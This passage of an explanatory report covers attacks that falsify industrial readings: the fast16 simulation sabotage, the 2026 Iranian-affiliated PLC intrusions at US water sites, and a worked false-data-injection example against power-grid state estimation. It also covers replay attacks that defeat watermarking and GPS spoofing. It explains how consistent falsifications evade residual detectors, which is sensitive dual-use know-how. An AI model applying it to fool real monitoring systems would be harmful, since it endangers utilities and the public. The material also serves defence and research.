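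SentinelLABS suggested that such errors could contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright highly doubts that they reached any real equipment. He expects that the engineers noticed bad results, failed repeatedly to fix them and perhaps began to blame one another. His version seems more likely if fast16 did reach its target, but he bases it on his knowledge of such programmes, and no account from anyone who worked on an infected computer is known.

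### What would have exposed it

According to SentinelLABS, checking the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. That system had to be out of the carrier's reach, such as a computer that had never been connected to the network. A better protected computer on the same network would probably have worked too, because fast16 checked for 18 common security products, mostly firewalls, before installing itself and normally gave up if it found any of them. Such a computer could have given the right answer while its neighbours gave the wrong one, but anyone who noticed the disagreement would still have had to believe that one computer over all the others.

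A different simulation program would also have worked, provided the attackers had not covered it. Switching from LS-DYNA to AUTODYN, a natural choice, would not have been safe. Two altered copies might have disagreed with each other, because the size of the reduction varied between versions, and Reversemode found that it also differed slightly between single- and double-precision calculations (those done with fewer or more digits). But simulation programs often disagree a little for innocent reasons, and the engineer could not have told from a discrepancy which result to trust, or that both were wrong.

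Hand calculations don't depend on the computer, but they are rough. An engineer who can estimate the stress in a tank to within 20 per cent will notice if a program reports a tenth of the true value, but not if it reports a value 5 per cent too low. Albright thinks that reductions of 1 to 5 per cent would not have looked unusual on the engineers' graphs. An expert might have done better by comparing the program's outputs with one another, because, as Symantec notes, changing a single output can leave it inconsistent with values that depend on it. In the tank example, the reported stretch of the wall might be too large for the reported stress. Even then, the engineer would have had to suspect the program rather than his own model, and Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers.

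A physical experiment would have been the most reliable check, since fast16 could change only the program's predictions and not how the metal behaved. If an instrument on a test piece repeatedly showed 150 units where the program predicted 135, the engineers would have had good reason to look for a fault in the program, though they might have spent months correcting their model first. But if Albright is right that the Iranian work had been cut back to simulation alone, they had no experiments to compare with the program's results. That would have made the software harder to check and a more attractive target.

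Anyone with the stored readings can correct a falsified weekly average, but engineers use simulations to get numbers that no instrument has recorded, so they can't look up the answer even if their sensor data is accurate. To check a simulated result, they have to calculate it again with a tool the falsifier hasn't altered, or build the thing and measure it. Running the calculation on twenty computers with the same altered software doesn't check it, because all twenty will produce the same result.

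## Falsified operator displays at US water and energy sites in 2026

Stuxnet and fast16 were special tools built for a few targets, but in 2026 attackers falsified operator displays in the United States with ordinary engineering software. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A), a joint advisory published on 7 April 2026 by six federal agencies, including the FBI, blamed a group affiliated with Iran that had been disrupting controllers since at least March. The group's targets included water and wastewater systems, the energy sector and local government facilities, and some victims lost money or had their operations disrupted. A revised version published on 22 July also reported tampering with safety functions.

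### Altered programs

The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. They connected from rented servers, using the setup software that Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens supply for their controllers. They copied the project file, which holds a controller's program and settings, and changed or deleted parts of the program. Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that the security company Censys found more than 5,200 Rockwell controllers exposed online, about three-quarters of them on US networks.

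Both versions of the advisory say that the attackers manipulated data on operator displays. A display normally gets its values from the controller, so someone who can rewrite the controller's program may be able to falsify the screen without tampering with the computer that runs it. The FBI and its partners do not say whether the attackers did it this way, which values were false or how anyone noticed. The advisory is good evidence that displays at real sites showed false data, but it doesn't say whether the staff believed the data.

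According to the July version, the changes also disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning its operators. Some of the changes were in Add-On Instructions, Rockwell's term for blocks of code that an engineer writes once and reuses. If one block handles the pressure limit for six tanks, altering it can affect all six, and comparing the tanks with one another would not reveal this shared compromise.

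At one American site, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the original logic for downstream functions but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The FBI doesn't name the site or the limits. In the tank example, the controller would still supply the next unit but would no longer close the inlet at 10 bar. The people receiving the supply would have no reason to complain, so a lack of complaints would not be evidence that the tank was safe.

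A dial gauge on the tank would not have exposed this file either. As long as the pressure stayed at 9 bar, the dial and the display would both have been correct. The missing limit would matter only when something else drove the pressure up. To find it before then, staff would have to feed the controller a simulated high reading and see whether it shut the inlet, or compare the controller's program with a trusted copy.

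The FBI recommends the comparison but warns that a backup may also contain malicious logic. The computer used for the comparison has to be clean too, because Stuxnet hid its additions when engineers viewed the program. For controllers that have a physical mode switch, the agencies advise leaving it in the "run" position, which prevents remote changes to the program. A remote attacker can't turn the switch. But staff have to check the program first, because the switch also locks in any changes an attacker has already made.

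### The 2023 campaign

An earlier campaign was much easier to notice. From November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices made by the Israeli company Unitronics and left anti-Israel messages on their screens. The FBI (2023) describes the group as a persona affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. At the water authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The authority took the system offline and ran it by hand.

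An operator who sees a slogan in place of a pressure reading knows at once that something is wrong. But the slogan proves only that someone changed the display, and this group had a record of exaggeration. An article from The Register, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), cites the security company Tenable as saying that the group spent its first two years claiming attacks on Israeli infrastructure that turned out to be invented.

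The July advisory adds that the 2023 attackers, besides defacing screens, replaced the valid program in the Unitronics controllers with their own code, and that investigators were still finding malicious code from that campaign. Evidently some owners did not check what their controllers were running, even after the defaced screens had made the attack obvious.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) connects the two campaigns by identifying the recent attackers as CyberAv3ngers. The FBI had said only that the group's earlier activity was similar. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens. The report describes a change from visible defacement to the manipulation of safety controls, and also reports targets in the United Kingdom.

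IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of the research, says the group prepared for 18 months by assembling and rotating rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software. The attackers probably used the same tools as real engineers, so their connections could look like authorised maintenance.

Unit 42 does not independently confirm that the safety logic was altered, though, because it cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which co-wrote the advisory. Its own evidence covers the servers, the scans for exposed controllers and some connections to those controllers. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 does not claim that any water became unsafe.

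### The Minnesota attacks

On 26 and 27 July, a few days after the revised advisory, attackers disrupted technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. It is unclear whether these attacks were part of the same campaign. Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, but CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reported that neither the state nor the federal government had publicly attributed the attacks, and that investigators were also considering whether somebody had posed as Iranian.

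According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, the state had found similarities in timing and technology but had not established a common source. The state counted a system as "impacted" if investigators found evidence of malicious activity, even if no one lost water. The FBI had received reports of attacks on water utilities in at least seven states. On 1 August, AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) added nine systems in Michigan, all operating safely, according to an official.

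These accounts don't establish that any screen showed a false reading. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* says that the Minnesota attacks reportedly locked operators out. In an August briefing, the security company Cyware described attackers setting passwords on controllers that had none, which would lock operators out. A lockout is disruptive, but operators at least know that they have lost their readings and have to get them some other way.

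In South St. Paul, public works staff found a problem early on Monday 27 July and switched to manual operation. The city told CBS News that the attack had not interrupted water or wastewater services or affected water quality or pressure. In Braham, a small city north of Minneapolis, staff noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. The tower normally holds enough drinking water for about two days, so residents did not lose water, but the city asked them not to water their lawns.

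Braham's staff found the problem before any automated alert arrived, and the city concluded that the pump had been off only briefly. That conclusion depends on the alert system working. An attacker who can stop a pump through its controller may also be able to stop the alert, as the group in the federal advisory did elsewhere, though nothing in the city's account suggests that this happened in Braham. The water level in the tower would be better evidence. A tower that holds two days' water loses about a quarter of it in 12 hours of steady use with no supply, so a nearly full tower rules out a long stoppage, provided that somebody checks the water itself or a gauge that doesn't depend on the controller.

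### What staff can check by hand

A worker at a pumping station can hear whether the pump is running and see whether a valve is open. A mechanical pressure gauge, in which a curved metal tube straightens as the pressure rises, needs no electricity or software, and it gives an independent reading if it has its own connection to the pipe. A glass tube on the side of a tank shows the water level, and a simple test kit measures the chlorine in a sample. But a digital panel beside the pump may be no better than the control-room screen if both get their values from the same controller. South St. Paul's assurance about pressure is therefore strong evidence if staff read a dial on the pipe, but much weaker if they read a digital panel.

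A hand reading covers one place at one moment. Someone who reads a gauge every four hours has an even chance of entirely missing a pressure rise that lasts two hours, about the length of Stuxnet's pressure attack at Natanz. A water network may also have dozens of sites and only a few people to visit them. When staff arrive, they can't see what happened the night before, and any records of it have usually come through the suspect controller. Testing for most contaminants requires a laboratory. Staff running a pump by hand may also have to do the job of the automatic shutdown, so someone must keep watching the gauge.

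### Encrypted readings can be out of date

Under the advisory, utilities should take controllers off the open internet and put a gateway, firewall or encrypted connection in front of any that still need remote access. These steps would make the 2026 attacks much harder, but the reading on a screen could still be out of date, as *ICS-Sniper* (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated in a laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

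They built two versions of a six-stage water treatment plant, one with simulated controllers and one with real ones. Both simulated the water and machinery and ran the central control software in the cloud. Their attacker controlled a router between the plant and the cloud, as a corrupt employee of an internet provider might. He could not read or alter the encrypted messages, but he could tell from their size and timing when the plant was about to move from one step to the next, and he blocked messages around those moments.

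In the simulated version, blocking messages for 14 minutes delayed the start of clean-water pumping by about 15 minutes, although the attacker dropped less than 5 per cent of the messages in the plant's working cycle. Another attack left a valve open for 9 minutes and 11 seconds after the matching pump had stopped. The researchers had installed detectors for network traffic and for process values, but no attack set off both kinds before it affected the plant.

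The encryption and the authentication both worked as intended, but when a message fails to arrive, the equipment keeps using the last data it received. Suppose a tank's last message, at 2:00, reported 9 bar, and an attacker blocks every later one. At 2:10 the pressure is 12 bar, but the screen may still show 9, and the signature on that reading is valid. Unlike in a replay attack, the intruder doesn't have to supply the old reading, because the receiving equipment already has it. A display that showed the age of each reading and blanked any that were too old would at least let operators see that current data was missing.

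The 15-minute figure is largely due to the set-up. The simulated controllers exchanged data only every 60 or 70 seconds, which made the attack last longer. The real controllers exchanged data every 5 to 10 seconds, and a minute of blocking delayed pumping by two minutes. A town with two days' water in its tower would not notice either delay. A late message could do more harm if it was meant to stop something. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a pump that keeps pushing water towards a closed valve until the pipe bursts, but they did not test this.

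*Cyber Threat Without Hacking into a System* (Hale, 2026) reports that the team is working on making the traffic less predictable and providing other routes for critical messages. A telephone call to someone standing beside the tank would be one such route.

### The cost of people and gauges

Keeping that person beside the tank around the clock is expensive. It takes about five full-time staff, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40, less holidays and sick leave. Mitra and colleagues note that cloud-based control is especially valuable to industries that run remote sites with few staff, so the utilities that rely most on their screens are likely to have the fewest people to check the readings.

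On 28 July, the day after the Minnesota attacks, CISA (2026) and partners in four other countries released guidance on disconnecting vital systems in a crisis. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) tells operators to build the ability to cut these systems off from all other networks while still providing the service. It warns that isolation will require manual processes and interrupt communication between systems, possibly for a long time, and that preparing takes time and money. Operators also have to remove hidden dependencies, such as a shared computer, a backup service or the clock signal that a plant takes from its corporate network.

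Full isolation may not be feasible for a utility with many scattered sites. For links that have to stay open, the guidance recommends strong encryption, which protects the contents of messages but, as the Canadian experiment showed, does not ensure that they arrive. It also recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of only some may miss a dependency. Each test takes staff time, but a utility that has never practised running by hand may discover during an attack that nobody remembers how. In a wider crisis, it would also compete with other utilities for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals.

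None of this is compulsory for American utilities. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the wider US programme is not binding regulation, though regulators, insurers and courts may come to expect compliance. A small town that can't afford a permanent crew could still fit mechanical gauges at its most important sites and send someone to read them at irregular times. One visit a day would catch a display that had been wrong for a week, but would probably miss an error lasting an hour.

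Disconnecting the network also doesn't repair a program that an attacker has already changed. According to Crowell & Moring, CISA wants operators to assume that intruders may already have access to their control networks. If an attacker has removed the 10-bar limit from the tank's controller, unplugging the cable won't restore it. Staff running the isolated plant need a trusted copy of the program as well as a gauge.

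## False data in power grid monitoring and the limits of consistency checks

Nobody can walk round a power grid to check that the control room's screens are right, so grid operators collect more readings than they strictly need. The laws of electricity determine how these readings relate to one another, so a reading that doesn't fit the rest is probably wrong. This check works well for detecting broken meters, but it fails when someone alters several readings together so that they still fit, an attack engineers call false data injection.

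### How operators estimate the state of a grid

The voltage in a grid rises and falls many times a second, and it peaks slightly earlier at some junctions than at others. Engineers express this difference in timing as an angle. Power flows along a line from the end that peaks earlier to the end that peaks later, and a larger difference in angle means a larger flow. An operator who knows the angle at every junction can therefore calculate the flow on every line and work out which lines would overload if a generator broke down.

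Control centres infer the angles largely from meters that measure power, a process called state estimation. Let *x* stand for the *n* unknown angles and *z* for the *m* readings, where *m* is larger than *n*. In a simplified model that engineers often use,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *H* is a table of numbers that the operator knows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and *e* is measurement noise. Because of the noise, no set of angles matches every reading exactly. The control centre's software picks the estimate *x̂* whose predicted readings, *Hx̂*, come closest to the actual ones, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

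The residual is the difference between the actual readings and the predicted ones. In the residual test, the software calculates the residual's length, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. An alarm goes off if the length exceeds a threshold *τ*, which the operator might set so that noise alone causes a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

The smallest useful example is a triangle of three junctions. The third junction is the reference, with angle zero, and the other two have angles *x*₁ and *x*₂. In suitable units, the flow on each line equals the difference in angle between its ends, so meters on the three lines read *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. If the true angles are (3, 1) and there is no noise, the readings are (3, 1, 2).

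If an attacker raises only the first reading to 4, no pair of angles fits (4, 1, 2), because 4 − 1 is 3 and the third meter reads 2. The closest fit is angles of 3.67 and 1.33, which predict readings of 3.67, 1.33 and 2.33. Each prediction misses its reading by about 0.33, so the residual has a length of about 0.58. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the alarm goes off.

### Falsifications that leave no residual

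If the attacker also raises the third reading to 3, the readings are (4, 1, 3). These fit the angles (4, 1), so the residual is zero. The operator believes that *x*₁ is 4 and that the line between the first two junctions carries 3 units of power, when it carries 2.

The reverse is more dangerous. If the line actually carries 3 units but is safe only up to 2.5, the attacker can subtract the same amounts and report (3, 1, 2). The operator sees a flow of 2, which is below the limit, and has no reason to reduce the load.

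Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that this works for any grid that fits the simplified model. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, which become

*z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*

These are the readings the meters would have given if the true angles had been *x* + *c*. The software therefore estimates the angles as *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which equals the old residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. If the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. In the triangle, *c* was (1, 0) and *Hc* was (1, 0, 1).

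Engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings whose errors were related. But Liu, Ning and Reiter point out in a longer version of the paper (2011) that those methods used the same comparison with *τ* to detect errors. A more elaborate test of the same readings against the same model would do no better, because the falsified readings match a state the grid could actually be in. The operator needs other information to suspect them, such as a forecast of demand or the state of the grid five minutes earlier, and an attacker can make the change harder to notice by increasing *c* slowly.

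An attacker who can't match *Hc* exactly can still use the margin left for noise. In the triangle, with a threshold of 0.5, someone who controls only the first meter can add up to 0.87 to its reading without setting off the alarm, which raises the estimate of *x*₁ by 0.58. The threshold limits this error, but not the error from an attack that matches *Hc* exactly.

| Readings the attacker changes | Readings received | Length of residual | Operator's estimate |
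|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 0 | (3, 1) |
| First | (4, 1, 2) | 0.58 | (3.67, 1.33) |
| First and third | (4, 1, 3) | 0 | (4, 1) |
| First and second | (4, 2, 2) | 0 | (4, 2) |

### How many meters an attacker has to alter

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard models of power grids, with 9 to 300 junctions (called buses). In every model, including the largest with 1,122 meters, altering four meters was enough to hide some error.

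The number stays small even in bigger grids because each angle affects only the meters near it, so most of the entries in *H* are zero. For example, a junction at the end of a single line affects the power measured at that junction, the power measured at its neighbour and the flow measured at each end of the line. An attacker who falsifies those four readings together doesn't have to change the other 1,118.

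An attacker can hide an arbitrary error more easily than a specific one. In the 300-bus model, the attacker needed to control about 10 meters in most cases, and never more than 27, to give one chosen angle a chosen false value. A desktop computer identified those meters in less than 1.4 seconds. For ten chosen angles, the attacker needed to control 60 to 140.

These figures assume that the attacker can pick the meters. Liu and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of meters, to represent an attacker who can use only the meters he manages to break into. With 30 per cent of the meters, he could hide an error about 60 per cent of the time in the 300-bus model but only about 10 per cent of the time in the 118-bus model. An operator who learns that an intruder has reached five meters therefore needs to know which meters they are.

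### How many readings the operator has to trust

Suppose the operator can fully protect some meters from the attacker. In the triangle, protecting only the third meter is not enough, because the attacker can add (1, 1, 0) to the readings. They become (4, 2, 2), and both estimated angles are one unit too high with no residual. If the operator protects the first two meters instead, the attacker can't change either angle without changing a protected reading, so any falsification leaves a residual. He can still alter the third reading slightly and keep the residual within the noise margin.

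Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always hide some false data. The operator must therefore protect at least *n* readings, as many as there are unknowns. Those *n* readings are enough only if they determine all the angles by themselves. In the triangle, any two readings do. In a larger grid, meters at opposite ends of the same line provide much the same information, so protecting both may be little better than protecting one. For the 300-bus model, the minimum is about 300 meters, more than a quarter of the total.

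An operator with enough trusted readings to rule out hidden falsifications could estimate the whole state of the grid from those readings alone. The other 800 or so make the estimate more precise and help find broken meters, but they add no security against an attacker who can alter all of them.

Protecting only some of the meters can still be worthwhile. When the third meter in the triangle is safe, the attacker can shift both angles but can't hide a change in the difference between them. An operator who mainly worries about an overload on the line between the first two junctions therefore needs only one trusted meter, on that line. The same applies to a minister who wants to know whether a city's main supply line is overloaded, provided someone she trusts can read the meter.

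### Working out which readings are false

An operator who gets an alarm knows that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. The readings (4, 1, 2) have three equally simple explanations. If the first meter is false, the angles are (3, 1); if the second is false, they are (4, 2); and if the third is false, they are (4, 1). The residual doesn't help the operator choose, because each reading differs from its predicted value by the same amount, a third of a unit.

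In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when an operator can recover a system's true state if up to *q* sensors give false readings and the operator doesn't know which. From one set of noise-free readings, the operator can always do so only if every possible change in the state would alter more than 2*q* readings.

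To see why, suppose a change in the grid's state alters exactly 2*q* readings. An attacker falsifies half of those readings to match the changed state and leaves the other half alone. Either state could then explain all the readings with *q* false sensors, so the readings give no reason to prefer one over the other. In the triangle, raising *x*₁ alone alters only two readings, which is not more than 2 × 1, so the operator can't be sure of recovering from even one false reading.

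An operator can count on recovering the true state of a system only if fewer than half its sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below half if the operator collects readings over several steps and knows exactly how each state leads to the next. The extra time helps because a change in one unknown quantity gradually affects more sensors, and the attacker has to falsify those as well.

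For the 300-bus model, the theorem's limit is 560 false meters out of 1,122, but a single set of readings guarantees recovery from far fewer. Some change in the grid's state alters only four readings, so the operator can't be certain of recovering from more than one false meter if the attacker chooses the place well. Readings over time might improve on this, but the theorem covers only "almost all" systems, and a grid whose *H* consists mostly of zeros may be an exception. The proof also needs a system that evolves in a known way, whereas the state of a grid depends on when millions of people switch on their appliances.

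The recovery method chooses the state that requires the fewest sensors to be false. This is sensible when an attacker has to break into sensors one at a time. But if five gauges correctly measure the pressure in a tank at 12 bar, and an intruder changes three of the readings to 9, the method gives 9 bar as the answer and marks the two correct gauges as false. If the readings all pass through one computer, falsifying three may be no harder than falsifying one.

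### Replay and secret test signals

An attacker can pass the residual test without any of this mathematics by using a replay attack. The recorded readings came from the real grid or plant, so they are consistent with one another, contain real noise, and pass the test again when replayed. In the notation above, replaying a complete set of old readings is a false data injection in which *c* is the difference between the old state and the present one. The attacker has to replace every reading that would otherwise show the change.

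Many industrial plants also have the controller predict each reading from earlier readings and its own commands, then check the prediction against the actual reading. A replay can pass this check too if the plant was running steadily both during the recording and at the start of the attack. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) describes replayed readings from a steady plant as statistically correct. Any small mismatch at the start fades as the prediction adjusts to the recording. The attackers at Natanz needed only a 21-second recording, which they replayed in a loop.

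Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, analysed this weakness and proposed a remedy. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its normal command. The plant responds to the altered command, so the signal leaves a faint trace in the readings a moment later. A replayed recording contains traces of old signals but not of the current one, so it keeps differing from the controller's predictions, which include the current trace. Engineers call the secret signal a physical watermark, and Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015) developed the idea further in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*.

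Suppose a controller holds a tank at 9 bar. Each minute it adjusts the valve at random so that the pressure settles 0.05 bar above or below the target, and the noise in a reading is typically 0.1 bar. One reading can't show whether the data are live or recorded, because the noise is twice as large as the adjustment. But the operator can multiply each deviation from 9 bar by the adjustment made that minute and average the results. The average approaches 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, if the readings are live, and zero if they are a recording, because recorded deviations are unrelated to today's adjustments. After about 45 minutes, the two results would be three standard errors apart. This test is cruder than Mo and Sinopoli's detector but works on the same principle.

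This method keeps the plant from running quite as well as it could, because the controller deliberately disturbs the pressure it is meant to hold steady. The valve also wears a little faster. A weaker signal does less harm but takes longer to reveal a replay. Halving the adjustment to 0.025 bar would increase the detection time from 45 minutes to about two and a half hours, longer than a pressure attack at Natanz lasted. Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, tried the method on WADI, a working model of a water distribution system, and had to solve several practical problems.

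The random signal also has to stay secret. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) considered an attacker who learns how the plant behaves by listening to both the commands and the readings. If he can work out the signal exactly, he can calculate the trace it should leave and add that to his false readings. They proved that Mo and Sinopoli's detector then can't distinguish the replay from normal operation, and in simulations of a chemical plant it failed to catch such an attacker.

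Rubio-Hernán and colleagues propose using several watermarks, and report that this detects both simple and better-informed attackers. This makes the signal harder to learn, but their proof still applies to anyone who learns it. An intruder inside the controller may not have to infer the random signal, because he can read it where the controller generates it. The secret signal and the program that looks for its trace therefore both need to be outside the component under suspicion.

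A watermark doesn't help much against *Hc* either. If an attacker adds a fixed amount to live readings, the trace of the random signal stays in place, so the operator still finds the signal he expects.

### What the attacker needs to know and reach

In their 2011 paper, Liu and colleagues concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks they described, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The attacker has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected breakdowns and is normally available only to the control centre. The attacker also has to alter meters in guarded substations, or alter their readings on the way to the control centre. Experienced staff might notice something odd even if the software didn't. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids.

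These objections apply most strongly to an outside attacker. A company that runs a grid already knows *H* and handles every reading, so it could falsify the readings and keep them consistent. If a regulator suspects the company of hiding overloads, even perfectly consistent readings are poor evidence that they are true.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) tries to show that outsiders can do without the layout as well. It uses the full equations of alternating current, in which the readings are not simple sums of the unknowns. The possible genuine readings form a curved surface in a space with one dimension for each meter, and the residual measures how far a set of readings lies from that surface. A falsification that moves the readings along the surface stays hidden, just as *Hc* does in the simplified model. This limit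 comes from the shape of the surface and does not depend on how the attacker finds it.

To find it, Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on past readings. They gave it the general form of the power equations, which is in any textbook, but not each grid's layout or line properties. In simulations of six grids with 14 to 200 buses, the false readings passed the residual test at least as often as honest ones were meant to. When the threshold was set to reject 5 per cent of honest readings, for example, at least 95 per cent of the false ones passed. They passed a detector based on machine learning even more often, perhaps because it compared them only with past data and not with a model of the grid.

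Xiao and Weng also prove that their method works, but the proof assumes that the network reproduces its training data exactly, including the noise. No real network does, so the simulations are better evidence. An attacker would still need a store of past readings and a way to replace the live readings with the complete new set that the method produces for the control centre. Xiao and Weng point out that outside companies increasingly process grid data, which may make past readings easier to steal, but this wouldn't necessarily help an attacker replace live ones.

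Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, criticise much earlier work for assuming that every junction has a sensor and, often, that the attacker can alter all their readings. The attacker they model sees and alters readings only from the sensors he has compromised, and does not know the grid's layout or the operator's detection methods. He uses past readings from those sensors to learn roughly how power and voltage vary together, then trains a neural network to produce false readings that look normal.

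On a simulated 300-bus grid, about 83 per cent of the sets of false readings passed the standard residual test, averaged across cases where the attacker controlled 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of the sensors. The attack also distorted the control centre's estimate of where demand lay by about 22 per cent, on the researchers' own measure.

A false-data attack with an 83 per cent pass rate would probably trigger an alarm if it continued. If each hourly set had an independent 83 per cent chance of passing, ten in a row would pass only about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for honest readings with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The operator would still have to take the alarms seriously, and one false set might be enough to cause harm if it arrived just before an important decision. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that readings outside the attacker's control can expose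 inconsistencies. This risk of detection is the practical difference between learning the rules approximately from some of the sensors and knowing *H*.

Defenders can use that difference. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that the differences in angle round any closed loop of lines must add up to zero. In the triangle, this means that the first reading minus the second minus the third should be zero. For (4, 1, 2) the result is 1. The operator knows which lines form loops and can check each loop separately, even without knowing the lines' exact electrical properties. An attacker who has learned the grid from past data will probably get some loops slightly wrong, but one who knows *H* will get them all right, as with (4, 1, 3), which gives zero.

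Too little noise may also reveal an attack generated by deep learning, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for this sign. A network trained on normal readings tends to smooth out their random errors, so its output may be more consistent than real meter readings ever are. An operator could catch this by adding a lower limit to the residual test, but that would not catch an attacker who adds *Hc* to live readings, because their noise remains.

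None of these studies reports such an attack on a working grid. Islam and colleagues used a year of hourly demand from PJM, an American transmission organisation, and Xiao and Weng used demand records from a Pittsburgh utility, but both teams simulated the meter readings. Xiao and Weng cite Stuxnet and Triton as real incidents, but neither falsified a grid operator's estimate. Triton was a program that attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

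The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, since a successful attack sets off no alarm. Intruders have also had easier options, such as rewriting a controller's program with the manufacturer's software. But a line overloaded through false data would still overheat, sag or trip. An investigator could then compare the control centre's stored readings with a power station's logs or a large factory's billing meter, as long as those records had never passed through the same system.

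## False satellite navigation signals on ships and aircraft

To falsify a power grid's readings, an attacker has to reach the meters or the network that carries their data. A satellite navigation receiver gets its input by radio, so an attacker needs only a transmitter that the receiver can pick up. The receiver then reports a false position even though it is working properly, as is true of any spoofed instrument and its readings.

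### Position from arrival times

Satellites in the American Global Positioning System (GPS) and similar systems, such as Europe's Galileo, broadcast the time and details of their orbits. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A signal that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite seem about 300 metres further away, because light travels that far in a microsecond.

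The receiver's clock is not accurate to a microsecond, so the receiver must calculate its clock error as well as its position. Suppose a ship is halfway between two beacons that are 600 km apart and transmit at the same instant. Each signal takes 1,000 microseconds to reach it. If both signals arrive a microsecond late, the receiver calculates that its clock is a microsecond fast and leaves the position unchanged. If the first beacon's signal arrives a microsecond late and the second's arrives a microsecond early, the receiver calculates a position 300 metres closer to the second beacon.

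A real receiver has to find three coordinates and a clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, give the equation for each satellite, which in slightly different notation is

*ρ* = ‖*x* − *s*‖ + *cb*

Here *ρ* is the measured distance, *x* the receiver's position, *s* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the receiver's clock error. Someone who controls the arrival times can therefore choose the position and time that the receiver reports. With more than four satellites, the receiver can run a residual test, but as on a power grid, false signals pass it if the attacker calculates them all from one false position.

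### How a false signal takes over

Satellite navigation signals weaken as they travel more than 20,000 km to Earth, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. In jamming, the transmitter sends noise and the receiver loses its position. Crews notice at once because the navigation equipment raises an alarm. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the satellite signals, and the receiver still shows a position, but a wrong one. There may be nothing in the signals to show that they are false, because civilian GPS signals have a public format and carry no authentication.

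The stealthiest method begins with false signals that give the correct position. MIT Technology Review's *"Spoofers" Use Fake GPS Signals to Knock a Yacht Off Course* (2013) describes a device, built for about $2,000, whose false signals reached the receiver in perfect alignment with the real ones and slowly grew stronger until the receiver followed them instead. An attacker needs to start changing the signals' arrival times only after that, so the reported position never jumps.

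In conflict zones the method is often cruder. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, says in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that powerful jamming first makes receivers lose the real satellites. They then search for anything that looks like a satellite signal and find the false ones, which are stronger than the noise. A crew may notice the interruption but think the problem is over when the receiver shows a position again.

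### The yacht experiment

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas took control of the course of the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht on its way from Monaco to Rhodes. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes the researchers' device, which was about the size of a briefcase. It received the real GPS signals through an antenna on the upper aft deck and sent false ones towards the ship's own antennas above the bridge. This let the researchers track the yacht's true position throughout.

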